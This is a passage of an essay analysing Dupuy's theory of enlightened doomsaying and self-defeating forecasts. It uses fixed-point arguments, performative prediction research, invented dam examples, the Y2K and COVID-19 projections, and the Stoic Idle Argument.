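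For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a graph. Let *a* be the probability that the forecaster announces and *f(a)* the true probability once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if *f(a) = a*, which makes *a* a fixed point of *f*. On a square graph with *a* along the bottom and *f(a)* up the side, both running from 0 to 1, the two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for *f* starts on the left edge, which lies on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which lies on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is an accurate public forecast. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the scholars used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous rule sending each point of a solid cube to a point in the same cube leaves at least one point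 where it is.

To use invented figures, suppose the dam has a 60 per cent chance of bursting if the engineer announces no risk. Each percentage point in her announcement prompts enough repair work to cut that chance by half a point, so *f(a) = 0.6 − 0.5a*. The accurate forecast solves *a = 0.6 − 0.5a*, which gives *a = 0.4*. If she announces 40 per cent, the town's repairs lower the risk to 40 per cent, and she is right. If she announces 60 per cent, the figure in her private notes, the repairs lower the risk to 30 per cent, and she is wrong.

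She could find the accurate figure by trial and error if she could repeat the exercise in many identical towns. After announcing 60 per cent and seeing a rate of 30, she would announce 30 and see 45, then announce 45 and see 37.5. Each miss is half the size of the last, so her forecasts approach 40. A stronger reaction to the forecast can prevent this. If *f(a) = 1 − a*, the accurate forecast is 50 per cent, but an engineer who starts at 60 will alternate between 60 and 40 for ever.

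### Where the fixed point fails or does not help

The 1954 result shows that an accurate forecast exists, but a forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. An engineer with many similar dams might learn this from experience, but someone who warns of a nuclear war has no earlier nuclear wars to learn from.

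There may also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing when depositors think failure unlikely, and a 95 per cent chance when they think it likely. A trusted analyst will be right whichever figure she announces. She cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, though the choice matters a great deal to the depositors. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits.

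The town's reaction may also change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the council ignores any announced risk below 30 per cent and rebuilds the dam at 30 per cent or above. The true risk is 60 per cent if the town does nothing and 5 per cent if it rebuilds. Announcing a figure below 30 per cent therefore leaves the true risk at 60 per cent, while announcing 30 per cent or more reduces it to 5 per cent, so no forecast the engineer announces can be accurate.

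Rules like this are common. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. Forecasts can also fail in less obvious ways. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

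Perdomo gets round the jump by letting the forecaster choose among announcements at random. He proved that such a forecaster can always be right on average, however people react, and that algorithms can find these forecasts efficiently. If eleven towns follow the 30 per cent rule, for example, the engineer can tell five of them that the risk is just under 30 per cent and the other six that it is exactly 30. The first five do nothing and can expect three burst dams between them, while the other six rebuild and can expect 0.3. The expected total is 3.3 bursts in eleven towns, or 30 per cent, which matches what she announced.

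She has still given every town a wrong figure and left five of them in danger for the sake of her average. Perdomo himself warns that forecasts can pass demanding statistical tests of this kind yet explain none of the differences between outcomes. The method also needs many cases, but Dupuy is mainly concerned with catastrophes that would happen only once.

### Being right or being effective

Even when an accurate forecast exists, announcing it may not be the best way to protect people. In the first dam example, announcing the accurate forecast leaves a 40 per cent risk that the dam will burst. If the engineer falsely announces that the dam is certain to burst, and the town believes her, the risk falls to 10 per cent, which saves more lives.

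This is a difficulty for Dupuy, who wants the prophet to find a fixed point that is also a good future. The mathematics does not guarantee that one exists. In the dam example, a forecast of 1 per cent would be accurate only if each point in the announcement cut the risk by 59 points instead of half a point, which means the town would remove nearly all the danger in response to a 1 per cent warning. Dupuy does not regard the tiny weight he gives the catastrophe as a probability, so this calculation does not apply to him directly, but he also needs people to react very strongly to a very faint threat.

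An engineer who exaggerates may also lose the trust that her warnings depend on. If she tells one town after another that its dam will certainly burst, nine dams in ten will hold, and later towns will hear about it. If they treat her "100 per cent" as though she had said 30, the risk falls only to 45 per cent, which is worse than the 40 per cent she could have achieved by being accurate and trusted. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, similarly warns that the platform would quickly lose trust if its predictions repeatedly "failed" because people acted on them. It recommends stating predictions as conditional probabilities and presenting several scenarios side by side.

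The example also assumes that a louder warning always prompts more repairs. *Save 2050* raises the possibility that people who trust a bleak forecast may instead panic, grab resources or give up. Residents who hear that the dam is certain to burst might move away instead of mending it. Dupuy quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that anyone certain of a coming war helps to bring it about, and that anyone certain of peace grows careless and also leads the way to war. If Jaspers was right, the safest announcement lies somewhere between the extremes, and a prophet cannot find it by reasoning alone because it depends on how his particular audience reacts.

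### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study these effects under the name "performative prediction". Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the framework in 2020. Until then, machine learning theorists had mostly assumed that a predictive model, a program that learns from past cases to predict new ones, doesn't affect the data it will be used on. In the new framework, the data depend on the model people use.

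Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the bank charges risky borrowers a high interest rate, the higher payments make them more likely to default. Some American school districts use a model to predict which pupils will fail to graduate, so that teachers can help them in time. Like a prophet of doom, these districts want the prediction to come out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical version, in which doctors predict that a person will develop a condition so that they can prevent it. The paper distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to bring about a particular outcome.

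Researchers in this field distinguish two kinds of success. A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data people produce while it is in use. It is *performatively optimal* if it makes the smallest errors when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. Stability is easier to check, because a company can retrain its model on current data and see whether the model changes. Checking for optimality means finding out how people would react to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while they are in use give no reason to replace them.

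The 2020 paper also showed that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data do not shift too much when the model changes and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. The dam examples follow a similar pattern. The engineer's forecast approaches 40 per cent when the town reacts mildly, but swings between 60 and 40 per cent when the town reacts more strongly.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that when predictions affect behaviour, a model can keep its errors small by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecaster says if she announces a probability of 50 per cent or less, and one point less likely if she announces more. She makes the smallest errors by announcing either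 0 or 100 per cent, because she is then wrong only one time in a hundred. If the event is a bank failure, a forecaster who cares only about her record has no reason to prefer announcing that the bank is safe to announcing that it will fail.

The usual ways of rewarding forecasters can also encourage mild steering. The Brier score penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between her announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the first dam example, the engineer's average penalty is 0.240 if she announces the accurate 40 per cent. It drops to about 0.239 if she announces 42.5 per cent, although the true risk is then only 38.75 per cent. The slightly higher forecast prompts more repairs and makes the result a little easier to predict, which lowers her average penalty by more than her error raises it.

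Economists have found a similar bias in forecasts that policymakers use. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that a forecaster who anticipates the policymaker's reaction will generally give a biased forecast, even when she is trying to be as accurate as possible. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that standard scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts when the forecasts influence the outcome. The bias is tiny and leans towards safety in the dam example, but it can lean towards disaster in Perdomo's, so people who rely on forecasters need to know what the forecasters' pay or reputation depends on.

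### What conditional warnings can do

Boeken and colleagues show how a conditional warning can succeed where every unconditional forecast fails. In their simplified model of the COVID-19 epidemic, policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecaster puts the chance of many infections above one half. If she announces a high chance, distancing keeps infections low, and if she announces a low chance, there is no distancing and many people are infected. They call this situation, in which the prophet cannot be right, the prophet's dilemma. The forecaster can still correctly warn that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it.

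She escapes it by saying that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever policymakers do, and together they give policymakers a reason to act. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, likewise projects future temperatures for different emissions paths.

This solution works only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through the action named in the condition. Suppose people who hear the epidemic forecast stay at home before the government decides anything. The number of infections "without distancing rules" will then depend on how frightening the forecast was, so the forecast again changes the outcome it predicts. The forecaster would have to add the public's behaviour to her conditions, but in a large crisis people may react in more ways than she can list.

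A conditional warning can also be dishonest. Suppose the town can reinforce its dam with concrete or with earth, and the engineer owns shares in a concrete company. She says an earth bank would probably fail, the town chooses concrete, and nobody finds out whether the earth bank would have held. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the general problem, in which a predictor can influence a choice by misreporting what each option would lead to.

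The paradox of the successful warning can be solved without changing ordinary ideas about time. The engineer in the town with the 30 per cent rule cannot give an accurate single figure, but she can truthfully say that the risk is 60 per cent without rebuilding and 5 per cent with it. Dupuy's reason for wanting a different solution must therefore be psychological rather than logical. He thinks that people do not believe what they know, so conditional warnings fail to move them.

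### Judging a warning that people heeded

Conditional wording does not settle who was right afterwards, because only one of the conditions comes true. Boeken and colleagues distinguish between being correct about what people can observe and being correct about what would have happened under the other condition. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market that puts one outcome at 85 per cent before the other outcome happens. The market may have been wrong. Or, in an election, the high figure may have made the favourite's supporters complacent and roused the other side. The record of prices and results does not show which explanation is correct.

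A quiet outcome may be hardly any evidence that there was never any danger, though people tend to read it that way. Suppose the townspeople think there is an even chance that their dam is unsound. An unsound dam bursts 60 per cent of the time without repairs and 5 per cent of the time with them, while a sound one always holds. If the townspeople ignore the engineer and the dam survives, they should lower their estimate of the chance that it was unsound from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent. If they repair the dam and it survives, they should lower their estimate only to about 49 per cent.

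The same uncertainty makes false alarms hard to identify. Dupuy discusses Philip K. Dick's story *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people who are about to commit crimes. A suspect protests that he has done nothing, and the police reply that he was going to. If the absence of a disaster counted as proof that a warning had prevented it, no heeded warning could be proved wrong, so judging one requires other evidence.

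The year-2000 computer bug provides an example of such evidence. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and public agencies were spending about $100 billion on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had invented or exaggerated the danger.

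Some countries that had done much less to prepare, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which supported the sceptics better than the quiet night itself did. But the comparison is imperfect, because those countries used many of the same commercial programs, which the manufacturers had corrected, and some of them depended less on old custom-built software. They may have benefited from repairs that others paid for.

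The computers themselves provided more direct evidence. Before 2000, engineers set the clocks forward on test systems and watched some programs fail. Afterwards, a few faults turned up in systems that nobody had properly fixed. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The bug was therefore real, and some repairs prevented harm. But this does not justify spending the whole $100 billion. Where a failure would do little damage, waiting to fix the system afterwards might have been cheaper.

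The early projections for COVID-19 are harder to judge. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour. Britain went into lockdown a week later. Critics later cited the figure of 510,000 as a failed prediction, but it applied only if both conditions held, and neither did.

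Sweden had no general lockdown in the spring of 2020, but it did not meet the projection's conditions either, because many Swedes worked from home and travelled less, and their government banned large gatherings. By the end of June about one Swede in 2,000 had died of the disease, compared with about one person in 130 in the British projection. No country was likely to meet the conditions, since people who see a dangerous disease spreading will usually try to avoid it. The projection could show how much was at stake if nobody reacted, but it was a poor guide to what would happen without a lockdown. Readers who took it as a measure of how many lives the lockdown saved were crediting the government with the effect of everyone's caution.

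People could check the forecast of what would happen with the new measures in place. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the United Kingdom would probably stay below 20,000 under those measures. A month later, deaths in hospitals alone had passed that number. The forecast was too low, which counts against the idea that the group always exaggerated. The error is also a reason for caution about the larger figure, because the same researchers made both forecasts.

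Researchers can sometimes do better by experiment. Biggs describes a well-known study in which psychologists told teachers that certain pupils, actually picked at random, had unusual potential, then compared them with the rest of the class at the end of the year. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions in a similar way to detect whether machine learning predictions are changing outcomes. A school district could withhold predictions about some pupils from their teachers for a time and see whether those pupils did worse. Nobody could run such an experiment on nuclear war, and few people would accept one during an epidemic.

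For dangers like these, forecasters can make claims that people can check before the main event or after preventing it. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of COVID-19 forecasters who predicted only short periods, in which new public health measures would have little effect on the figures. Before the repairs begin, the engineer with the dam can write down where the cracks are and how deep they run. If the repair crew opens the wall and finds sound concrete, she was wrong about the dam even though it held.

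## Projected time: how a fixed future is supposed to prompt action

Someone who gives a conditional warning assumes that the future is open. When an engineer says that a dam will burst in April unless the town repairs it, she describes two possible futures, and the town chooses between them. Dupuy calls this view of time "occurring time" and draws it as a decision tree. A single line represents the past, and it branches wherever people can act in more than one way. What actually happens is one path through the branches.

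In occurring time, a town that repairs its dam turns the flood into a branch that nobody took. It will always be true that the flood could have happened, and the townspeople can point to this to justify the expense. Dupuy accepts that this makes sense, but he thinks it motivates people poorly. *Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores, 2022) explains that people who see a disaster as one branch among many can always hope that they are already on a safe one, whatever they do.

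Professional forecasters use the tree too. In the 1950s Gaston Berger, a French philosopher and civil servant, coined the word *prospective* for the study of several possible futures side by side, which became the scenario method. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that its defenders confuse two reasons for drawing up more than one scenario. A couple planning a wedding may prepare for both rain and sun because they do not know what the weather will be. They may also have two guest lists because they have not yet decided whom to invite, and research cannot tell them which list is right. Dupuy and Grinbaum also object that scenario writers usually treat human decisions as an external variable, although people base their decisions partly on the forecasts they read.

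Dupuy's alternative is projected time, which he draws as a loop between the past and the future. In one direction, what people do causes the future in the ordinary way. In the other, people anticipate that future and react to it. The loop closes when their reactions produce the future they anticipated, which is the same condition that makes a public forecast accurate. Dupuy thinks people already live with such loops. They discuss next year's inflation or the result of an election as though it were already fixed, even though they know they will produce it themselves.

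The loop does not need anything to travel backwards in time, because Dupuy relies on a distinction between causing something and merely varying with it. Shores illustrates this with his own location in Ankara. If he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago. His earlier location therefore depends counterfactually on his present one, although his present location did not cause it. In projected time, people who imagine acting differently hold the future constant and let the past vary instead. Shores asks how the future can depend on present actions causally but not counterfactually, since people who acted differently would presumably cause a different future. Philosophers debate when such reasoning is sensible in their work on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

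Dupuy does not claim that time really is a loop. Shores quotes a 2013 talk in which Dupuy said that a metaphysics must be consistent but can be "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. He compares it to choosing a non-Euclidean geometry because it is more convenient. Someone who treats a catastrophe as fixed is supposed to be frightened by it, which is harder if she remembers choosing the belief for that effect. The geometry comparison leaves out this difficulty, because a surveyor who treats the earth as flat when measuring a field needs only the right area.

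### Impossible, necessary and certain

In projected time there is only one future, so Dupuy concludes that whatever never happens is impossible. In *de Fato*, written in 44 BC, Cicero reports a similar view from the Greek logician Diodorus Cronus, who counted as possible only what is true or will be true. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus disagreed, holding that a jewel is breakable even if nobody ever breaks it. Diodorus defended his view with a proof called the Master Argument, which starts from the premises that past truths are necessary and that nothing impossible follows from something possible. Dupuy says he had to find a new solution to this argument to work out projected time, but he agrees with Diodorus about the jewel.

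Projected time leaves no room for ordinary prevention. The townspeople have a reason to repair the dam only if a flood is possible. If the repairs work, the flood never happens, which in projected time means it was never possible, so the townspeople had no reason to make the repairs. Dupuy himself concludes that prudence in projected time can never take the form of prevention.

Dupuy avoids plain fatalism by adding that an event becomes necessary only when it happens. Until the flood occurs, it is possible that it won't, but once it has occurred, it will always have been necessary. Dupuy finds this attitude in ordinary life, as when relatives say after a fatal accident that it was bound to happen, though none of them thought so the day before. He also finds it in the story of Oedipus, who kills his father in a chance quarrel at a crossroads. The audience sees the killing as both accident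 and fate.

Shores shows how this could let a prophecy be true and still not come true. Suppose Noah says on Monday that by Wednesday the flood will necessarily have taken place. If Wednesday is dry, his statement is false from then on. But Dupuy holds that the truth of a statement about necessity depends on when someone makes it, so he can say that Noah's statement was true on Monday. This is consistent, but if a dry Wednesday does not count against what was true on Monday, Noah's listeners have less reason to care whether his prophecy is true.

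The backward-looking view also raises a problem about motivation. If the flood becomes necessary only by happening, people who want to act beforehand have to imagine themselves afterwards. Guggenberger (2017), in *Enlightened Doomsaying*, says they will then inevitably ask what they could have done to prevent it. This question assumes they could have acted differently, so it belongs to occurring time. The exercise seems to motivate people by reminding them of an alternative that does not exist in projected time.

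Dupuy insists that a future can be necessary without anyone being certain of it. The product of 4,837 and 9,216, for example, can only be one number, but a person who has not done the multiplication is not certain what it is. People can also be certain of something false, as when a woman is certain that she locked the back door but left it open.

Dupuy uses the distinction to correct the novelist C. P. Snow, who wrote in 1960 that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. He says Snow should have written "mathematical necessity". The prediction was wrong even with this correction, since the powers did not make the reductions and the war did not come. By the rule that whatever never happens is impossible, a nuclear war in the 1960s was impossible.

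The distinction between a necessary future and a certain one matters in Dupuy's quarrel with the French collapse writers. In a 2019 book, Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, called the collapse of globalised society certain by about 2030 and said that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that such announcements discourage people from acting and so make the collapse more likely. But anyone who believes that a flood will necessarily happen is also certain that it will. To keep necessity distinct from certainty, Dupuy has to leave the content of the fixed future partly open, which is why he calls it necessary but indeterminate.

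### A fixed future that people want

Dupuy's best example of projected time is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, who ran the national planning commission from 1959 to 1966. Officials, employers and trade unions met to agree on a picture of the economy at the end of each five-year plan. The plans were not binding on private companies. The economist Roger Guesnerie described the aim as an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to prompt the actions that would make it real.

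An invented example shows how this could work. A steelmaker will not build a new mill unless carmakers are going to buy more steel, and the carmakers will not expand unless other industries hire workers who can afford cars. If everyone expects growth of 2 per cent, they invest cautiously and the economy grows by 2 per cent. If everyone expects 5 per cent, they build the mills and factories and get 5 per cent. Either forecast comes true if people believe it, so the planners can announce the better one. But if they promise 12 per cent, companies run short of workers, growth stops at 6 per cent, and nobody trusts the next plan. Dupuy makes the same point when he says that any utopia would do without the requirement that the loop close, meaning that people's reactions to the forecast must bring about the future it describes.

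In this case a group acts as its own prophet. Its members know that the future depends on what they do, but they agree to treat it as a fixed point of reference. Dupuy calls this agreement a convention. He says it makes the future necessary but not a destiny, because the members imposed that necessity on themselves.

Dupuy also says that Guesnerie's definition makes sense only in projected time, which is doubtful. The steelmaker needs to believe only that the carmakers will probably expand. She can know that they might not, and keep the drawings for a smaller mill in case they don't. A decision tree can show the planners publishing a target, companies reacting to it, and the economy then growing.

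The history of the French plans is also inconclusive. French governments also steered cheap credit to favoured industries and owned several of the largest companies, so the shared image of the future was only one influence on investment. West Germany, whose governments distrusted planning, grew fast in the same period.

Planning for growth also differs in practice from averting catastrophe. Most of the people around Massé's tables stood to gain if the economy grew. Shores points out that companies selling fossil fuels profit from the path that leads to climate disaster, and that some rich people may hope to shelter from the consequences. He doubts that they would adopt a shared image of the future at their own expense, and he thinks noticing this could discourage everyone else.

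### A fixed future that people want to avoid

Dupuy first tries to invert Guesnerie's formula. The town would then need an image of the future repulsive and credible enough to prompt the actions that would prevent that future. He sees that this is self-contradictory, because if the town avoids the flood, it cannot have coordinated its actions around a future that contained the flood.

Dupuy compares the problem to an old figure in literature, the killer judge, who executes people for crimes they are going to commit. In Voltaire's *Zadig* (1747), a hermit drowns a fourteen-year-old boy and then explains that the boy would have murdered his aunt within a year. Because the boy is dead, the murder that the hermit knew about will never happen.

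In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* (1956), police stop crimes that three people with the gift of foresight have predicted. When the three disagree, the police follow the majority. Dupuy quotes an officer who remarks that it is not the future if the police stop it from happening. Dupuy is most interested in the dissenting opinion, which stays on file beside the official one, as it does at the US Supreme Court. He thinks a prophecy of doom should likewise announce a happy outcome while leaving the disaster faintly visible, like a watermark.

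The plot of Dick's story suits Dupuy less well than its title. The police chief, Anderton, learns that he is going to kill a man he has never met. The first report predicts the murder. The second takes into account that Anderton has read the first, and predicts that he will change his mind. The third takes into account that he has read the second, and predicts that he will kill the man after all. The first and third look like a majority, but they describe different futures. Anderton does kill the man, and the third report is correct because no later report changes his mind. The disaster is therefore in the prediction that holds and the happy outcome is in the dissenting report, which is wrong, whereas Dupuy wants the happy outcome to be in the prediction that holds and the disaster in the dissenting one.

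Dupuy's loop also needs a prediction that still holds after people have reacted to it, and a plain prediction of catastrophe would not hold. If a fixed future flood sent perfectly effective signals back to the present, people would prevent it, and there would be no flood to send the signals. He therefore leaves a flaw in the loop and qualifies the upside-down formula. The image of the future should now set off the actions that would block it, "barring an accident".

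Dupuy gives the accident a very small probability, ε. He says that because deterrence has a probability ε of failing, it works with a probability of 1 − ε. In occurring time this would be trivial, since anything that fails 1 per cent of the time works 99 per cent of the time. He thinks it is not trivial in projected time, because the claim does not hold when ε is exactly zero. The future would then contain no catastrophe to frighten anyone, and deterrence would not work at all.

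Dupuy treats the accident as already part of the future, "rather like a slip of the pen", and not as a branch that people might or might not take. The fixed point is a superposition (a term from quantum physics) of the catastrophe's occurrence and its non-occurrence. He closes with a line from the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, "the future is inevitable, but it may not occur". Simmons (2016), in *Reasoning the Disaster*, gives the fuller wording, in which the future is "inevitable and precise". The omission matters because Dupuy's indeterminacy rules out a precise future.

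Dupuy and Grinbaum see the attitude the method calls for in Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that some attack would inevitably get through, but that his job was to make sure it did not. But Stevens faced many plots, and ordinary probability explains his remark well. If each plot has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the police should expect to stop any particular one, yet the chance that at least one of sixty succeeds is about 95 per cent. A catastrophe that could happen only once cannot be both avoidable and inevitable in this way.

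### Whether ε is more than a small risk

The break at zero does not require a new theory of time. Suppose that in the earlier dam example the true risk *f(a)* falls along a curve as the announced risk *a* rises, with

*f(a) = 0.6e^(−ka)*

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k* measures how strongly the town reacts. If the engineer announces zero, nobody repairs anything and the true risk is 60 per cent. Zero is therefore never an accurate forecast, however large *k* is. As *k* grows, the accurate forecast gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it. This is the pattern Dupuy describes, in which a very small danger sustains itself and no danger at all does not, and the town has lived in occurring time throughout.

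Ordinary deterrence works in much the same way. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) says that criminal justice can function only if it sometimes fails, because people need to see what happens to those who break the law. Those failures are past burglaries and trials, which anyone can look up. A disaster that must never happen leaves no such record, so Dupuy has to place the failure in the future. This explains why he wants ε to be a feature of the future itself, but it does not show that it is one.

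Dupuy's descriptions of ε have changed. In his 2005 talk he called it a probability. In an article that year, he and Grinbaum wrote that the catastrophe's "vanishing, but non-zero weight" was not an objective probability and had nothing to do with how often such things occur. In 2020 he ruled out probability altogether, arguing that probabilities apply to alternatives (the dam bursts *or* it holds), whereas a necessary future contains only conjunctions (it bursts *and* it holds).

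The weight looks very much like a probability. Dupuy wants it to be as small as possible, and in the 2005 version the two weights add up to one. If it is something else, it is hard to say what it measures, and Dupuy needs to explain how anyone could tell whether a policy had lowered it. When April comes, the dam will either have burst or not. The "and" describes how people are supposed to think about the future before then, which they can also do by keeping two possibilities in mind.

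Quantum physics does not supply the missing meaning. Physicists distinguish a superposition from ordinary ignorance because a superposition produces different results. When they fire particles at a barrier with two slits, fewer particles land in some places with both slits open than with only one open. If each particle had some chance of going through one slit and some chance of going through the other, opening a second slit could not reduce the number arriving anywhere. Physicists explain the pattern with quantities called amplitudes, which can cancel each other out. Dupuy's ε and 1 − ε never cancel, and he describes no observation that would come out differently if the future were indeterminate instead of merely unknown. By 2020 he had set the analogy aside because it raised too many problems, though he kept the word "indeterminacy".

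### How strongly people would have to react

The formula also shows how strongly people must respond to a forecast for ε to be very small. An accurate forecast of 5 per cent requires *5% = 60% × e^(−0.05k)*, which gives a *k* of about 50. For an accurate forecast of 1 per cent, *k* must be about 409. The last column below shows how a town with each value of *k* would respond to a warning of one chance in a thousand.

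| Accurate forecast | Value of *k* needed | True risk after a warning of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5.5 | 59.7 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 50 | 57.1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 409 | 39.8 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 6,397 | 0.1 per cent |

On hearing that there is one chance in a thousand of a flood, the town must remove a third of the danger to reach an ε of 1 per cent, and nearly all of it to reach 0.1 per cent. The formula is invented, and a different curve would give different figures, but a smaller ε always requires people to do more in response to a lower predicted chance of disaster.

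Dupuy's main argument against precaution is that people do not react like this, even to disasters they know are coming. He and Grinbaum add that people facing an event unlike anything they have experienced avoid thinking in probabilities at all, and usually do nothing if they are free to. Relying on a tiny ε therefore seems to assume the responsiveness that Dupuy's method is meant to create.

If people responded very strongly to forecasts, successive forecasts would also swing, as in the town that alternated between 60 and 40 per cent. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that a society has to keep revising its picture of the future, because no single prediction stays valid. Suppose *k* is 50, so that the accurate forecast is about 5 per cent, and the engineer starts slightly too high at 6 per cent. The true risk falls to 3 per cent. If she announces 3 per cent next year, the town relaxes and the risk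 rises to 13.5 per cent. When she announces 13.5 per cent, the alarmed town cuts the risk to 0.07 per cent. When she announces 0.07 per cent, the town relaxes again and the risk rises to about 58 per cent.

### Necessity as the motive

Dupuy's best reply is that this arithmetic assumes an audience that hears "1 per cent" and reacts to a small risk, whereas his audience is supposed to react to the fact that the catastrophe is part of its future, whatever the weight. In *The War That Must Not Occur* he writes that if a catastrophe is merely possible, "then its non-occurrence is equally possible", and people will not be motivated enough to put it off. He therefore tells them to concentrate on the worst outcome however small "the degree of its future necessity" may be. On this reply, the method produces a high *k*, so Dupuy does not have to assume one.

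The reply answers the charge of circularity, but it relies on an ambiguous phrase. Two outcomes can be equally possible without being equally likely, and people often act against dangers they consider merely possible. Parents fence garden ponds without believing their child is bound to drown. Dupuy himself approvingly quotes Karl Jaspers's view that only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can act rationally to ward it off. Such vigilance does not require believing that the disaster is necessary.

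Dupuy and Grinbaum mention the certainty effect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People dislike a loss much more when it is certain than when it is only probable. But Dupuy says people must not be certain of the catastrophe, and he cites no evidence that necessity without certainty has the same effect on people. The certainty effect can also make people reckless. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000, 92 per cent took the gamble, although its expected loss was larger.

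If people treat catastrophes as necessary, they lose a way of setting priorities. Dupuy limits his rule to disasters on a monumental scale, but these include nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. A government has to divide one budget among them, and it cannot do so if each is necessary. Once it asks which is more likely, or which it can do more about, it is weighing probabilities and costs again.

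Dupuy also explains how necessity might lead to action by treating the catastrophe as inevitable but undated. He says humans may be able to postpone it for ever. Shores builds a simplified model on this idea, in which people never relax because they know disaster will come as soon as they do. The model needs no ε, and every year without disaster is consistent with the prophecy. Shores wonders why Dupuy does not settle for something like it.

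Death is inevitable but has no fixed date, and it does not make people passive. They see doctors and give up smoking because they may die at fifty or at ninety, depending partly on what they do, so they are choosing between branches. They do not expect to postpone death for ever. If people did postpone a catastrophe for ever, it would never happen, and by Dupuy's own rule it would have been impossible from the start.

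### The Idle Argument

The worry that fate makes effort pointless is much older than Dupuy. Greek philosophers called it the Idle Argument or Lazy Argument, and used it against the Stoics, who believed that fate governs everything. *The Lazy Argument* translates the version in Cicero, which concerns a sick man. He is destined either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is destined will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Bailly, in *Brennan Chapter 16*, notes that the argument applies to almost any future event, and so to everything a person might do.

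Chrysippus answered that fate settles actions together with their outcomes. A man fated to wrestle at Olympia cannot wrestle there "whether or not he has an opponent", because wrestling takes two. Similarly, the sick man may be fated to recover *by calling a doctor*, in which case it is false that he would recover without one. Ferreira (2012) discusses the three ancient sources for this reply: Cicero, the Christian writer Origen, and the philosopher Diogenianus as Eusebius quotes him.

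The reply exposes a mistake in the argument. The fact that a man will recover does not mean that he would recover whatever he did. But critics doubt that the reply answers the deeper worry. The Stoic scholar Keith Seddon, quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, says that it leaves the fatalist's position untouched, because calling the doctor was fated too. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient follower of Aristotle, made a similar attack. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one version of his argument succeeds, though most of his other objections to the Stoics fail.

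How someone can reason about what to do depends largely on what he knows. The sick man has not been told his fate, so he can reason that if he recovers, it will probably be because he saw a doctor, and that is reason enough to send for one. Chrysippus's answer also fits Dupuy's happy example, French planning, well. The planners had announced the outcome, but they could reason in the same way because they wanted it and it would come about only through their own investment.

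Chrysippus's argument that fated events come about through our own actions gives people no reason to try to prevent a fixed catastrophe. If the people of a town know that their dam will burst, then the flood will follow whatever they do. Perhaps they will repair the wrong wall or start too late. Even if their own actions help bring about the flood, they have no reason to expect that better actions would stop it. They could still prepare for it, for example by moving their furniture upstairs.

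With the ε in place, the dam holds in the fixed future, barring an accident, because people were afraid it would burst. Chrysippus's answer then works again, since that future includes both the safety and the fear that produces it. But a townswoman who understands this knows that the fixed future is safe, and she has to stay afraid of a flood she expects her fear to prevent. Shores asks why people could not simply fix on a future without the catastrophe, given that they would still have to act to bring that future about. That would make the method much more like Massé's planning. Dupuy would object that people who are sure of a safe future grow careless, so he needs them to keep seeing the flood in it.

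## Newcomb's problem and the dispute over rational choice

Dupuy's loop requires the past to depend counterfactually on the future without being caused by it. If April were going to be different, a town's people would foresee that and might act differently in March. Without this dependence, the fixed future would be something people had made up, and they would react to it the same way whatever was coming.

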